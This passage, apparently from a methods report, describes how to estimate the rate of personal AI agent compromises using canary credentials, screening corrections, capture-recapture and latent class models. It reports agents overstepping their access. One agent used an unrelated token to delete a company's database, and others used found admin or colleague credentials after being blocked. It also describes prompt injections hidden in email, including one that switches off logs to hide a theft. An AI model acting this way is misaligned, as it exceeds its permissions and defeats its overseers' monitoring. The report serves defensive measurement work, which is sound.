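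Chauhan and Revankar imitated the character patterns of real credentials so that a canary wouldn't stand out by its length or prefix. That might defeat a simple filter, but a personal agent's canary must also be something the agent's owner would plausibly have. A database password would look odd in the files of someone who uses an agent only for email and travel, while a hotel loyalty scheme login might not.

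Tripwire shows that details outside the planted data can also reveal a canary. The invented people had plausible names, addresses and phone numbers, but to be open, the team registered accounts for them from internet addresses that clearly belonged to the university. An attacker who stole a site's registration records could have used those internet addresses to find and avoid the canaries.

### When the agent uses the canary itself

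Canary credentials work well for websites because only a thief has a reason to try them. But a personal agent reads the same files as the thief and may try any credential that looks useful, especially if its own login has just failed.

An agent can set off a canary without any theft by using the planted credential itself. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a case involving a real credential at the company PocketOS in April 2026. A coding agent couldn't complete a task because its credentials didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the company's main database. If that token had been a canary, it would have fired even though no thief was involved.

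To measure how often agents use a password they come across, researchers planted an administrator's password in a database and gave agents ordinary tasks with restricted permissions. The agents saw the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24, mostly after the database had blocked something they tried to do. That is 0.6% of all trials but 23% of those in which the agent saw the password. All the models were small enough to run locally, so larger ones could behave differently.

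Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested three more capable models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. They continued 100 real coding sessions with another AI model playing the user. In each continuation, the simulated user asked the agent to publish its work, but the agent's login was rejected and a colleague's working credential was in a nearby file. The agent used the colleague's credential in one to six of the 100 sessions, depending on the model.

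Even the low end of that range could produce enough false alarms to obscure real thefts in a canary study. Suppose that, among 10,000 agents, 400 have a login rejected during the study and then come across the canary. If 3% of those 400 try it, there will be 12 alarms even if nothing was stolen.

A legitimate agent may trigger a canary even when it has the right credential. Ghifiardi gave an agent the correct key in its instructions, but it went to the debugging page, found the canary and used that instead. The system then cut off the agent's access, which for a personal agent would interrupt a task such as booking a flight. Ghifiardi recommends treating a triggered canary as a strong signal but not proof, and responding in ways that are easy to undo.

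Agents are less likely to set off canaries by accident if the canaries would not help with the user's tasks. A login for an unused shopping account is safer than a second key to the storage service that the agent uses every day, though the login may also be less attractive to a thief. Researchers should also run agents with canaries in a closed environment that no attacker can reach. Any firings there are false, so researchers can use these runs to measure the false firing rate for the estimator. The test agents need realistic tasks, including some with failed logins, or the measured rate will be too low.

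The source of a login can also help distinguish theft from the agent's own use of a canary key. A login from another country an hour after the agent read the key suggests theft more strongly than a login by the agent itself. But an attacker could tell the agent to use the key from the user's own computer, so confirming some alerts would require activity records.

### Thefts that don't fire, and firings from other thefts

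A thief can benefit from stolen information without using it in a way that a canary would detect. Someone who copies a tax return or a medical letter may only want to read it. Most attackers who entered Tripwire's mailboxes seemed to be quietly collecting email. Tripwire could detect them because they had to log in, but a thief who gets an agent to forward the same emails doesn't have to.

Canaries therefore detect the theft of credentials much better than the theft of private information. If attackers only read private information in half of all compromises, the average chance that a canary fires is half of what researchers would measure from credential thefts alone. In the earlier example, the true compromise rate would be 2.4% instead of 1.2%.

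Researchers can catch some of these thefts by searching the agent's outgoing text for the canary, instead of waiting for someone to use it. Chauhan and Revankar's simplest detector of this kind raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless requests but caught only 30% of attacks within a single exchange. In their test of slow leaks, a canary-based detector caught 6%. Encoding or paraphrasing a secret can hide it from a text search.

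Canaries can also lead researchers to overcount agent compromises, because a canary can fire after a theft that did not involve the agent. If researchers plant a login in a user's mailbox, a thief who guesses the mailbox password can find and use the login without touching the agent. The canary would correctly reveal a theft, but not a compromise of the agent.

For comparison, researchers could plant the same kinds of canary in the mailboxes of people who don't use agents. If 12 in 10,000 canaries fired for agent users and 5 in 10,000 fired for the others, the difference would be 7 in 10,000. With the same invented chances as before, the estimated rate would be 0.7%. This works only if both groups face similar risks apart from the agent, but people who adopt agents early may have more accounts for thieves to attack. Researchers could also put the canary somewhere only the agent normally reads,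 such as its memory, although a thief who controls the whole computer could still find it.

The date of a theft can also be uncertain, because a canary that fires shows only that someone took it after the researchers planted it. With Tripwire, that could leave a window of more than 18 months. For an agent, researchers could narrow the window by planting a new canary each month and deleting the old one. If March's canary fired in August, the theft would almost certainly have happened in March, unless a copy survived in a backup or the agent's memory.

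### The ethics of false data in real accounts

Tripwire's team didn't ask the websites for permission. DeBlasio argues that sites with poor security might have refused, which would have biased the result, and that a few extra accounts did the sites very little harm. The university's lawyers judged the legal risk low. Planting false data in someone's private email without asking would be much harder to defend, since the user or the agent may act on it.

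Researchers could tell volunteers that the study will plant canaries, but not what the canaries are or where they will be. Volunteers would then be less likely to avoid or test the canaries, but some might still become more careful with their agents, which would lower the compromise rate during the study. The volunteers would also differ from people who refused, as in any study that needs consent.

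The false data must not be able to cause harm. A canary key should give access to nothing, and a canary card should never complete a payment. Fake medical facts or appointments are a bad idea, because an agent could pass them to a doctor or rearrange someone's day around them. A convincing fake, such as a login for a private bank, could also make the user look richer and attract more attention from the thief.

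Other people also need protection from attackers who take over fake accounts. In the webmail study, an attacker used three of the fake accounts to write blackmail messages to people whose details had leaked from Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people. Onaolapo and colleagues had routed all outgoing mail to their own server, so the messages never reached anyone. Their university's ethics board had approved the study. Google closed 42 of the study's accounts for suspicious activity.

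When a canary fires, the researchers should warn the user quickly. Tripwire's email provider sent login reports only occasionally, so the team told some companies about breaches many months after the first login, and two companies complained about the delay. None of the sites told its customers about the breaches the team found. A personal agent's owner can change passwords and disconnect the agent at once, but only if someone checks the canaries every day. The warning would not affect the count, since the researchers would already have recorded the firing.

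When the study ends, the researchers should remove every canary they can find, including copies in the agent's memory. Otherwise the agent might give its owner a false password years later.

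## Correcting for breaches that detectors miss and alarms that are false

Scanners, session reviews and canaries all miss some compromises and sometimes raise false alarms. If researchers know how often each error happens, they can estimate the number of compromises from the number of alarms. The canary estimator was a simple example of this method. Epidemiologists have used a more general version since the 1970s, because medical tests also miss cases and give false positives.

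### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A detector flags compromised agents at a rate equal to its sensitivity. It also flags uncompromised agents, at a rate of 1 − specificity. The share of all agents that it flags is therefore:

observed rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity))

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

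Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, proposed for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 150 of 10,000 agents, or 1.5%. The corrected compromise rate is 0.005 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.85%, which is about 85 agents. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,915 agents, so about 99 of the 150 flags are false. The remaining 51 are correct and represent 60% of the 85 compromised agents. The raw count of 150 is therefore too high, even though the detector misses 40% of compromised agents.

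If the specificity is 98.5% instead, the estimate is zero, because the detector would flag 150 of 10,000 agents even if none were compromised. The table shows estimates for the same 150 flags under other assumptions.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 40% | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 1.3% | 0.85% | 0.63% |
| 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 98% | −1.3% | −0.86% | −0.64% |

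Specificity matters more than sensitivity because nearly all the agents are uncompromised. Lowering specificity by half a percentage point adds about 50 false flags, while lowering sensitivity by ten points removes eight or nine true ones. Near the 0.85% estimate, a one-point error in specificity changes the estimate about 117 times as much as the same error in sensitivity.

### When the answer is impossible

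A true rate can't be negative, so researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero. Doing so hides the fact that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. The mismatch may be due to chance, or the detector may have behaved differently in the study than in the tests that measured its errors.

The ClawHub scanners show the second problem. Xiong and Zhang estimated that VirusTotal had a specificity of 84.5%, so it would wrongly flag about 15% of the skills that their reviewers would have passed. But VirusTotal flagged less than 8% of the whole registry. With those numbers, the formula gives an impossible compromise rate of about −80%. With the language-model scanner's figures, it gives about 40% for the same registry. The error rates came from a pool of 276 skills, and VirusTotal's error rates clearly don't apply to the other 65,000.

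*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula also fails when sensitivity equals 1 − specificity. The detector then flags compromised and uncompromised agents at the same rate, so its flags give no information about which agents are compromised, and the formula divides by zero.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They had people read 100 test conversations that the agent's automatic quality gate had also checked, and these reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate had flagged none of the conversations. It responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so its sensitivity to these defects was apparently zero, and no formula could have recovered that count from its results.

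An AI model was also scoring the agent's conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but nobody had connected its notes to the gate. A company whose security monitor reports no breaches should check that the monitor can report one.

### How well researchers must know the error rates

Researchers usually measure sensitivity and specificity in a validation study, by running the detector on cases whose true state they already know. That study has its own chance errors. Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance (the square of the standard error) includes them:

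variance = [o(1 − o)/n + Se(1 − Se)t²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − t)²/r] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here o is the observed rate among n agents and t is the corrected rate. Se is the sensitivity, measured on m compromised agents, and Sp is the specificity, measured on r uncompromised ones. When compromises are rare, t² is tiny and (1 − t)² is close to 1, so uncertainty about sensitivity hardly affects the result, while uncertainty about specificity has almost its full effect.

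Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and was negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be zero or much higher than 5.3%. About 80% of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

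The same thing would happen with agents. Suppose researchers had measured the invented detector's error rates on 100 compromised and 1,000 uncompromised agents. The estimate of 0.85% would have a standard error of 0.57 points, too large to rule out a true rate of zero. Running the detector on 100,000 agents instead of 10,000 would reduce the standard error only to 0.54 points, whereas measuring specificity on 10,000 uncompromised agents instead of 1,000 would reduce it to 0.27.

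*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows that correcting rates with a small validation sample can give impossible results. An AI judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Researchers can also reduce the number of false flags. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) suggests giving a second, independent test to everyone who tests positive. If a second detector with 99% specificity checked the 99 false flags in the example, only about one would remain. The second detector would also miss some real breaches that the first one flagged, so researchers would need to know the combined sensitivity of the two. The detectors' errors would also have to be unrelated. If both flag any large file sent to a new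 address, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

### A Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis treats the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity as three unknowns. It starts with a prior, a set of weights that describe how plausible each value is before the study, with no weight on rates below zero. It then gives more weight to combinations of the three values that fit both the number of flags and the validation results. Adding up the weights of all combinations that share a true rate shows how probable that rate is.

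A dispute from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows the difference this can make. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus, and 50 tested positive (1.5%). After adjusting for the makeup of their sample, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times as many people as the number of reported cases.

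Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the results in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. In earlier trials, the test had been negative for 399 of 401 samples without antibodies and positive for 103 of 122 samples with them. Allowing for uncertainty in the test's false positive and false negative rates, they obtained a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8% for the infection rate.

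The interval includes zero because 401 samples, two of them misclassified, are too few to estimate the specificity precisely. The best estimate is 99.5%, but a test with a specificity of 98.5% would make two or fewer errors in 401 samples about 6% of the time. At 98.5%, 3,330 people without antibodies would produce about 50 positive results, the number observed.

The researchers later added validation data, for a total of 13 studies of specificity and three of sensitivity. Gelman and Carpenter allowed the test's accuracy to differ between studies, and the interval widened to between 0% and 16%. Because there were only three studies of sensitivity, under their model the test could have had very low sensitivity in Santa Clara and missed many infections. When they assumed that accuracy varied less between studies, the interval narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%.

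That assumption was reasonable for a manufactured blood test but is harder to defend for an agent monitor, whose sensitivity may depend on the attacker, the model and the user's settings. A Bayesian analysis of silent breaches with a weak prior could therefore give an interval too wide to be useful. A stronger prior would narrow the interval, but the result would mostly reflect the researchers' assumptions.

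Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, tested several methods on nearly a million simulated data sets. The traditional intervals around the Rogan–Gladen estimate contained the true rate much less often than they should have. The Bayesian intervals and a newer non-Bayesian method by Lang and Reiczigel performed well. But the true rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so few of the simulations resembled a search for rare breaches.

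### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Capture-recapture can estimate how many compromises two detectors both missed, even if nobody has separately measured the detectors' sensitivity. The Danish scientist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen first used the method in the 1890s to count plaice in a fjord, according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022). A researcher marks some fish, releases them and later takes a second catch. If a fifth of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, it probably contains about a fifth of all the fish.

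Suppose one detector finds 60 compromised agents, another finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. The second detector found 12 of the first one's 60, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all compromised agents, its 40 imply a total of 200:

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ number on both = (60 × 40) ÷ 12 = 200

This formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

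((60 + 1) × (40 + 1)) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 191

The two lists contain 88 different agents, so more than half of the estimated total appears on neither list. The usual 95% interval around Chapman's estimate runs from about 117 to 265 and accounts only for chance variation.

Gjertsen and colleagues checked the method against a fuller count of deaths from injuries at work in Norway between 2000 and 2003. The labour inspectorate recorded 171 deaths, the national cause-of-death register recorded 141, and 98 were in both, so the two registers together had 214. The formula gives an estimated total of 246. When the researchers searched two registers of compensation claims, they found 32 more deaths, which brought the actual count to 246.

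The perfect match was partly luck, since pairing the labour inspectorate's register with one of the compensation registers gave an estimate of 265. The count of 246 is also a minimum, because 58 of those deaths were in only one of the four registers and others may have been in none. But both estimates were much closer to 246 than the 171 deaths in the most complete register.

### When the lists break the rules

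*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* sets out the four assumptions the method needs when applied to disease records. Both lists must cover the same fixed population, researchers must be able to match cases between them, neither list may depend on the other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. The formula also counts every entry on a list as a real case.

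Norway's registers all used the same personal identification numbers, so their records were easy to match. Agents have no such number, so one list might identify an agent by its email account and another by its computer. If researchers failed to match four of the 12 shared agents, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300. False flags can also inflate the estimate. If 20 agents on the first list and ten on the second were false alarms, and none of these were on both, the correct estimate would be (40 × 30) ÷ 12, or 100. Reviewers should therefore confirm the flags before comparing the lists.

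Unequal chances of detection are harder to correct for. Suppose 200 agents are compromised, 100 by malicious skills and 100 by brief injections that leave few traces.

| | Compromised | On first list | On second list | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 100 | 50 | 35 | 17.5 |
| Brief injections | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 40 | 18 |

The detectors work independently within each group, but both find malicious skills more easily, which raises the overlap to 18 and lowers the estimate to (60 × 40) ÷ 18, or about 133. Estimating each group separately would in principle give the right answer, but an expected overlap of half an agent is too small to work with.

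The estimated total is too low when the lists tend to contain the same cases and too high when they tend to contain different ones. In 1998 Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web from the overlap between search engines. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) recounts that they recognised their result as a lower bound, because the engines tended to find the same pages. An estimate from lists of compromised agents would probably also be too low, particularly if a security team runs the second detector on agents that the first has flagged. But if one detector covered mostly hosted agents and the other mostly self-run ones, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

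The estimate excludes breaches that neither detector could ever find. Another 100 such breaches would leave both lists and their overlap unchanged, so the estimate would still be 200.

With a third list, researchers can allow for links between pairs of lists, which is why *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. But they still have to make an assumption about the cases missing from every list, and the data can't test it.

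### A test on AI agents' logs

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions were missing from agents' activity records. The study estimated actions rather than compromised agents, but the true total was known, so the test shows when the method works.

In each run, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions totaling 316 to 353 actions. Partway through, the test system shut down the two relays that delivered the activity logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 6.8% of the actions were missing from every record.

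The main estimate compared the activity logs with a different kind of evidence, the stored data and outgoing messages that remained at the end of the run. Its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. The interval from an estimate based only on the overlap between the two activity logs did so in only 10 of those runs. Both logs had usually lost the same actions because their relays went down together. About 56 actions per run were missing from both logs, and the overlap estimate accounted for fewer than two of them.

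Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, apparently in most cases because the laptop running them had gone to sleep or was low on battery. Counting all 23 as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.

In simulations, the method could fail unnoticed. When the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left nothing in the final state, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it barely widened. When records were matched by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier, the interval contained the true number only 40% of the time in one of the two test environments.

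An attacker could easily cause the same failure. An injected instruction might make the agent forward a document, delete the sent message and switch off the log. That theft would be missing from both kinds of evidence for the same reason. Theodoro concludes that people have to check the assumptions by examining how the logs work, since the estimate itself won't show when they are false.

### Three detectors and no known truth

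Latent class models estimate the true compromise rate and the error rates of several detectors together, even when no one knows which agents are compromised. They assume that every agent belongs to one of two hidden (latent) groups, compromised and uncompromised, and that the detectors make errors independently within each group.

With three detectors, each agent has one of eight possible patterns of results. The shares of agents with each pattern must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely the true rate and each detector's sensitivity and specificity. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) gives the general formula. For agents that all three detectors flag, it becomes:

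share = (t × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃) + ((1 − t) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃))

In an invented population of 100,000 agents, 1% are compromised, and each detector has 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity:

| Detectors that flag the agent | Compromised | Uncompromised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 96,060 | 96,124 |
| One | 288 | 2,911 | 3,199 |
| Two | 432 | 29 | 461 |
| Three | 216 | 0 | 216 |

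Researchers can't see the two middle columns, but they can see how often the detectors agree. Each detector flags about 1.6% of agents, so if the flags were unrelated, all three would flag the same agent less than once in 100,000 agents, on average. They agree on 216, which suggests a group of agents with something in common. The model estimates the size of that group and the error rates that best explain all eight patterns. It can also estimate the number of compromised agents that no detector flagged, which is 64 here.

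The model's main weakness is that it can't identify what the group has in common. Suppose 200 people change jobs and tell their agents to forward old files to a new address, and all three detectors flag this. The model would probably count most of those agents as compromised. If all three detectors have the same blind spot, the model would count the compromised agents they miss as uncompromised.

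Doctors have used these models to question the standard test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The test, called culture, involves growing the bacteria from a patient's sample. Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, examined results from culture and four blood tests. The results came from 320 adults with fever at a hospital in northeast Thailand, according to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, which reuses the data.

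The researchers assumed that a positive culture was always correct but that a negative one might be wrong. They also tried several assumptions about whether the blood tests made the same mistakes. *Burden and Risk Factors of Melioidosis in Southeast Asia*, a review, puts the sensitivity of culture at 60%, so culture misses about four in ten infections. Anyone who treated culture as always correct would count a blood test's correct positive result as a false alarm whenever culture had missed the infection. Researchers could make the same mistake with a new breach detector, counting its correct alarms as false, if they judged it against human reviewers who miss silent breaches.

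Two detectors alone don't provide enough information to fit a latent class model. The Hui–Walter method adds a second population with a different true rate, such as light users alongside heavy users, and assumes that each detector's error rates are the same in both. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) used the method to estimate two error rates for each of two computer classifiers, then compared the estimates with the known values. Three of the four were within about three percentage points, but the fourth was off by ten. An error of that size could badly distort an estimate of a 1% compromise rate, especially if it were in specificity.

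### Breaches that nobody has found yet

Comparing months after the same delay, as with activity records, makes trends fair but leaves recent counts too low. If researchers know how long discovery usually takes, they can correct those counts by dividing the number found so far by the chance of finding a breach within the time that has passed:

estimated breaches = breaches found so far ÷ chance of discovery within the elapsed time

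If researchers have found ten breaches that began in a certain week, and 50% of breaches are found within the time that has passed since then, they estimate that 20 breaches began that week.

There appear to be no figures on how long breaches of personal agents go undetected, but Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes such figures for company networks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans working undercover as IT staff.

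The table applies both medians to ten breaches found so far. It assumes that an undiscovered breach has the same chance of discovery every day.

| Time since the breaches began | Share found (median 14 days) | Estimated total | Share found (median 122 days) | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 29% | 34 | 4% | 256 |
| 28 days | 75% | 13 | 15% | 68 |
| 90 days | 99% | 10 | 40% | 25 |
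| 365 days | Nearly 100% | 10 | 87% | 11 |

The choice of median detection time makes little difference to the estimate for breaches that began a year ago, but it changes the estimate for last week's breaches by a factor of more than seven. It also affects annual totals. If breaches began at a steady rate and counting stopped on the last day of the year, researchers would have found about 95% of that year's breaches with a median of 14 days, but only 58% with a median of 122 days.

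Assuming that an intrusion has the same chance of being detected each day is convenient, but it describes real intrusions poorly. Under that assumption, a median detection time of 14 days would mean that practically no intrusion lasts 400 days, yet Kutscher reports that intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware stayed hidden for nearly that long. A study of agents should use the full range of observed delays, separated by type of attack, instead of a single median.

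Mandiant's figures cover only intrusions that someone found and Mandiant investigated. An undetected intrusion has no recorded length, so the true typical duration could be much longer. Better detection could even raise the median by uncovering old intrusions that investigators would previously have missed. Mandiant (2026) links the latest rise to long intrusions on network devices that usually lack standard monitoring.

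The delay correction therefore estimates only how many breaches people will eventually find. To estimate all breaches, researchers must also divide by the share that anyone ever finds:

all breaches = found so far ÷ (share ever found × chance that those are found within the elapsed time)

If people have found ten breaches after 28 days, and the chance of finding a discoverable breach by then is 75%, about 13 will eventually come to light. If people ever find only 20% of breaches, the total is about 67. That 20% is a form of sensitivity with no time limit. Researchers who have instead measured the share of all breaches their detector catches within 28 days should divide the ten by that share alone, because it already accounts for the delay.

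A new study will also underestimate how long breaches take to discover. After six months, it can't include a breach that took a year to discover, so its recorded delays will be too short and its correction too small. Deleted logs make this worse, because investigators may be unable to tell when an old breach began. Kutscher warns that the standard practice of keeping logs for 90 days causes this problem with BRICKSTORM.

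### Where evidence on sensitivity can come from

The Rogan–Gladen formula requires a measured sensitivity, and the Bayesian version requires some evidence about it. The delay correction requires knowing what share of breaches anyone ever finds. Capture-recapture and latent class models estimate sensitivity from the agreement between detectors, but researchers need outside evidence to check whether the detectors' mistakes are independent.

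The most direct way to measure a detector's sensitivity is to plant harmless test attacks and count how many it catches. If the true sensitivity is about 60%, it takes around 92 independent attacks to measure it to within ten percentage points. The test attacks need to resemble those of real criminals, including attacks that are hard to notice. Using past breaches instead would be easier but would probably overestimate sensitivity, because the only known breaches are those someone noticed.

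Random reviews of unflagged cases, like those for activity records, also provide evidence of what detectors miss. Xiong and Zhang sampled skills from every combination of scanner results and weighted each sampled skill by the number of skills it represented. This let them examine rare combinations closely without giving those combinations too much influence on the overall rates.

An AI model that reviews the records needs the same checks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to AI judges, using examples with known answers, and describes how to split those examples between the two true states to get the narrowest interval. For the invented detector from the start, the best split would be about 24 uncompromised agents for every compromised one if all test agents cost the same. Uncompromised agents are also easier to obtain, since researchers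 can run them in a closed environment.

Error rates can change when the model, the users or the attacks change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of measurements for several AI models requires the judge to have the same error rates on all of them. A monitor validated on one version of an agent may produce more false alarms on the next, simply because the new version uses its tools differently.

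When nobody has measured a detector's sensitivity, a good measurement of its specificity still gives a lower bound on the compromise rate. In the first example, with 1.5% of agents flagged and 99% specificity, the true rate is about 0.5% if the detector catches every compromise, and higher if it misses any. At 10% sensitivity, the true rate would be about 5.6%. Researchers who can't narrow that range should publish all of it.

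## A study design that combines the methods

Canaries, activity records and user reports each miss compromises that another method could find, so it makes sense to use all three on the same agents. Nobody appears to have published such a study of personal agents, but several projects in 2026 tried parts of one.

In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) used a method from medicine called the cohort study, in which researchers follow a defined group and record who falls ill. They followed 200 agents through the same 18 tasks in a sandbox and counted how often an agent went beyond its assigned folder, for example by searching the rest of the system. This happened in 18% of tasks. Nobody attacked these agents. They suggest following deployed agents in a similar way, but warn that those agents may behave differently.

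The security company Dragos ran a much larger test, planting canaries in two million prompts (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Dragos sent the prompts, each with its own fake secrets, to AI services between July and November, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Thieves used keys stolen from three companies that run AI models, and none of the three knew about the theft until Dragos told them. One attacker copied every request Dragos sent to one company during a few short periods in October.

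Dragos wrote the prompts itself, so its test measures theft from model providers and doesn't give a rate for personal agents. The testing will continue. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three of them and was adapting the researchers' method.

Studies of people using agents are still small. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) covers 20 people who each used OpenClaw in a single session.

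### Choosing the agents

The study needs a defined population, because a count of incidents can't give a rate without one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues publicly disclosed agent failures, but nobody knows the size of the agent population they came from. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that usage data for AI systems is mostly not public.

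The study could cover adults in one country who, on a given date, have a personal agent that can read their email. Surveying the public to find them would be very expensive. If 2% of adults had such an agent, researchers would have to contact 600,000 people to find 12,000 users, even if everyone replied. Drawing names at random from the customer lists of companies that host agents would be cheaper.

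Self-run installations would need another source. Bitdefender reports that its security software has detected employees installing hundreds of OpenClaw agents on company machines, so a security company could help find some of these installations, though only among its own customers. The published rate should apply only to the kinds of users these lists cover.

Researchers should draw names first and then ask for consent, which at least shows how many people refuse. The Montreal malware trial chose its 50 participants at random within categories such as age and field of work, but only from people who had already answered an advertisement.

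The sample should include enough users of each major agent and model, and of each level of permission (for example, whether the agent can send email without approval). But a sample of 12,000 would be far too small to estimate a separate rate for every combination, because three agents, four models and three permission levels make 36 combinations, with an average of about 333 users per combination.

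### What the participants agree to

All 12,000 agents would carry canaries, and a random 2,000 would also keep full activity records. Reviewers would check the flagged sessions in those records and a random sample of the other sessions. Everyone should consent to both parts before researchers choose the 2,000. Otherwise, the people with records might be the ones most willing to share them.

Researchers could ask for further consent when they need more private data. In the Montreal trial, participants gave extra written permission before anyone collected their browsing history or suspicious files. Some people may refuse, leaving a suspected compromise unresolved. Researchers should then publish two rates, one that counts these cases as compromises and one that doesn't.

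The researchers should also send canaries in their own prompts to the model providers that participants' agents use, as Dragos did. If these fire too, a participant's canary may have leaked from the provider rather than from the agent. The protocol should specify in advance whether such thefts count toward the compromise rate. They are probably best reported separately, since a safer agent would not prevent them.

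Dragos's test also shows why a canary link is weaker evidence than a canary key: a link can trigger an alert even when no outsider has stolen anything. The Chinese-language article *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that MiniMax, an AI company, found that its own security system had been extracting links from some requests and opening them.

### Planted test attacks

A planted test attack is a harmless attempt to compromise the agent of someone who has agreed to receive such attempts without knowing when they will come. For example, researchers could send an email with hidden text that instructs the agent to send a random code to the researchers' server. If the code arrives, the researchers know the attack worked and can check whether the flags caught it and whether the user noticed.

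Researchers also need to know whether the agent read the email. In the test runs that *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes, the agent read the planted injection only 53% of the time. It showed the unwanted behaviour in 20% of those runs, or about 11% of all runs. Counting unread injections as failed attacks would make the agents look almost twice as resistant as they were.

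An invented set of results might look like this:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Test emails sent | 2,000 |
| Emails the agent read | 1,000 |
| Codes that reached the server | 100 |
| Successful attacks that the program flagged | 60 |
| Successful attacks that the user noticed | 4 |

The attack success rate is 10%, and the flags have a sensitivity of 60%, give or take about ten points. Users noticed 4% of the successful attacks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 10%. Without this measurement, anyone estimating compromises from user reports would have to guess the "share noticed". The measurement is still imprecise, since each compromise that a user notices could represent anywhere from 10 to 90 compromises.

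Collecting enough successful attacks becomes harder as models improve. At the 0.21% success rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, agents would have to read about 48,000 test emails to produce 100 successes. Researchers could instead install a harmless test skill that sends the code directly. This would still test the flags and the user, but not the agent's resistance to attack.

For canaries, a test skill could instead search for saved passwords as a thief would, then report only whether it found the canary. Researchers could also use the canary themselves to check that the alarm works. Neither test shows how often a real thief would use the canary, so researchers have to estimate that by running confirmed malicious skills on test agents, as described earlier.

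Test attacks can also cause accidents. An agent might send real data along with the code, so the server should discard everything except codes it recognises. The researchers should also delete their instructions from the agent's memory after each test.

### Why tests can make detection look too good

Real attacks may be harder to detect than test attacks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from a different problem, detecting when AI agents have seen the answers to their own tests. Two AI scanners almost always flagged the transcript when researchers had told the model to reveal that it had seen the answers, but they caught only 15 and 17 of the 32 naturally occurring cases that people had identified.

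A large gap between the detection rates for test and real attacks would badly distort the estimated compromise rate. Suppose flags catch 90% of test attacks but 50% of real ones. If they catch 45 real compromises, dividing by 0.9 gives an estimate of 50, when the true number is 90.

Canaries have the same problem, because a real thief may try to avoid them and a test skill won't. Weinberg's simulated scans detected 39% of template-made fakes. If real thieves skipped the same share of canaries, and tests had suggested a canary sensitivity of 10%, the true sensitivity would be 6.1% and the estimated compromise rate would be about 40% too low.

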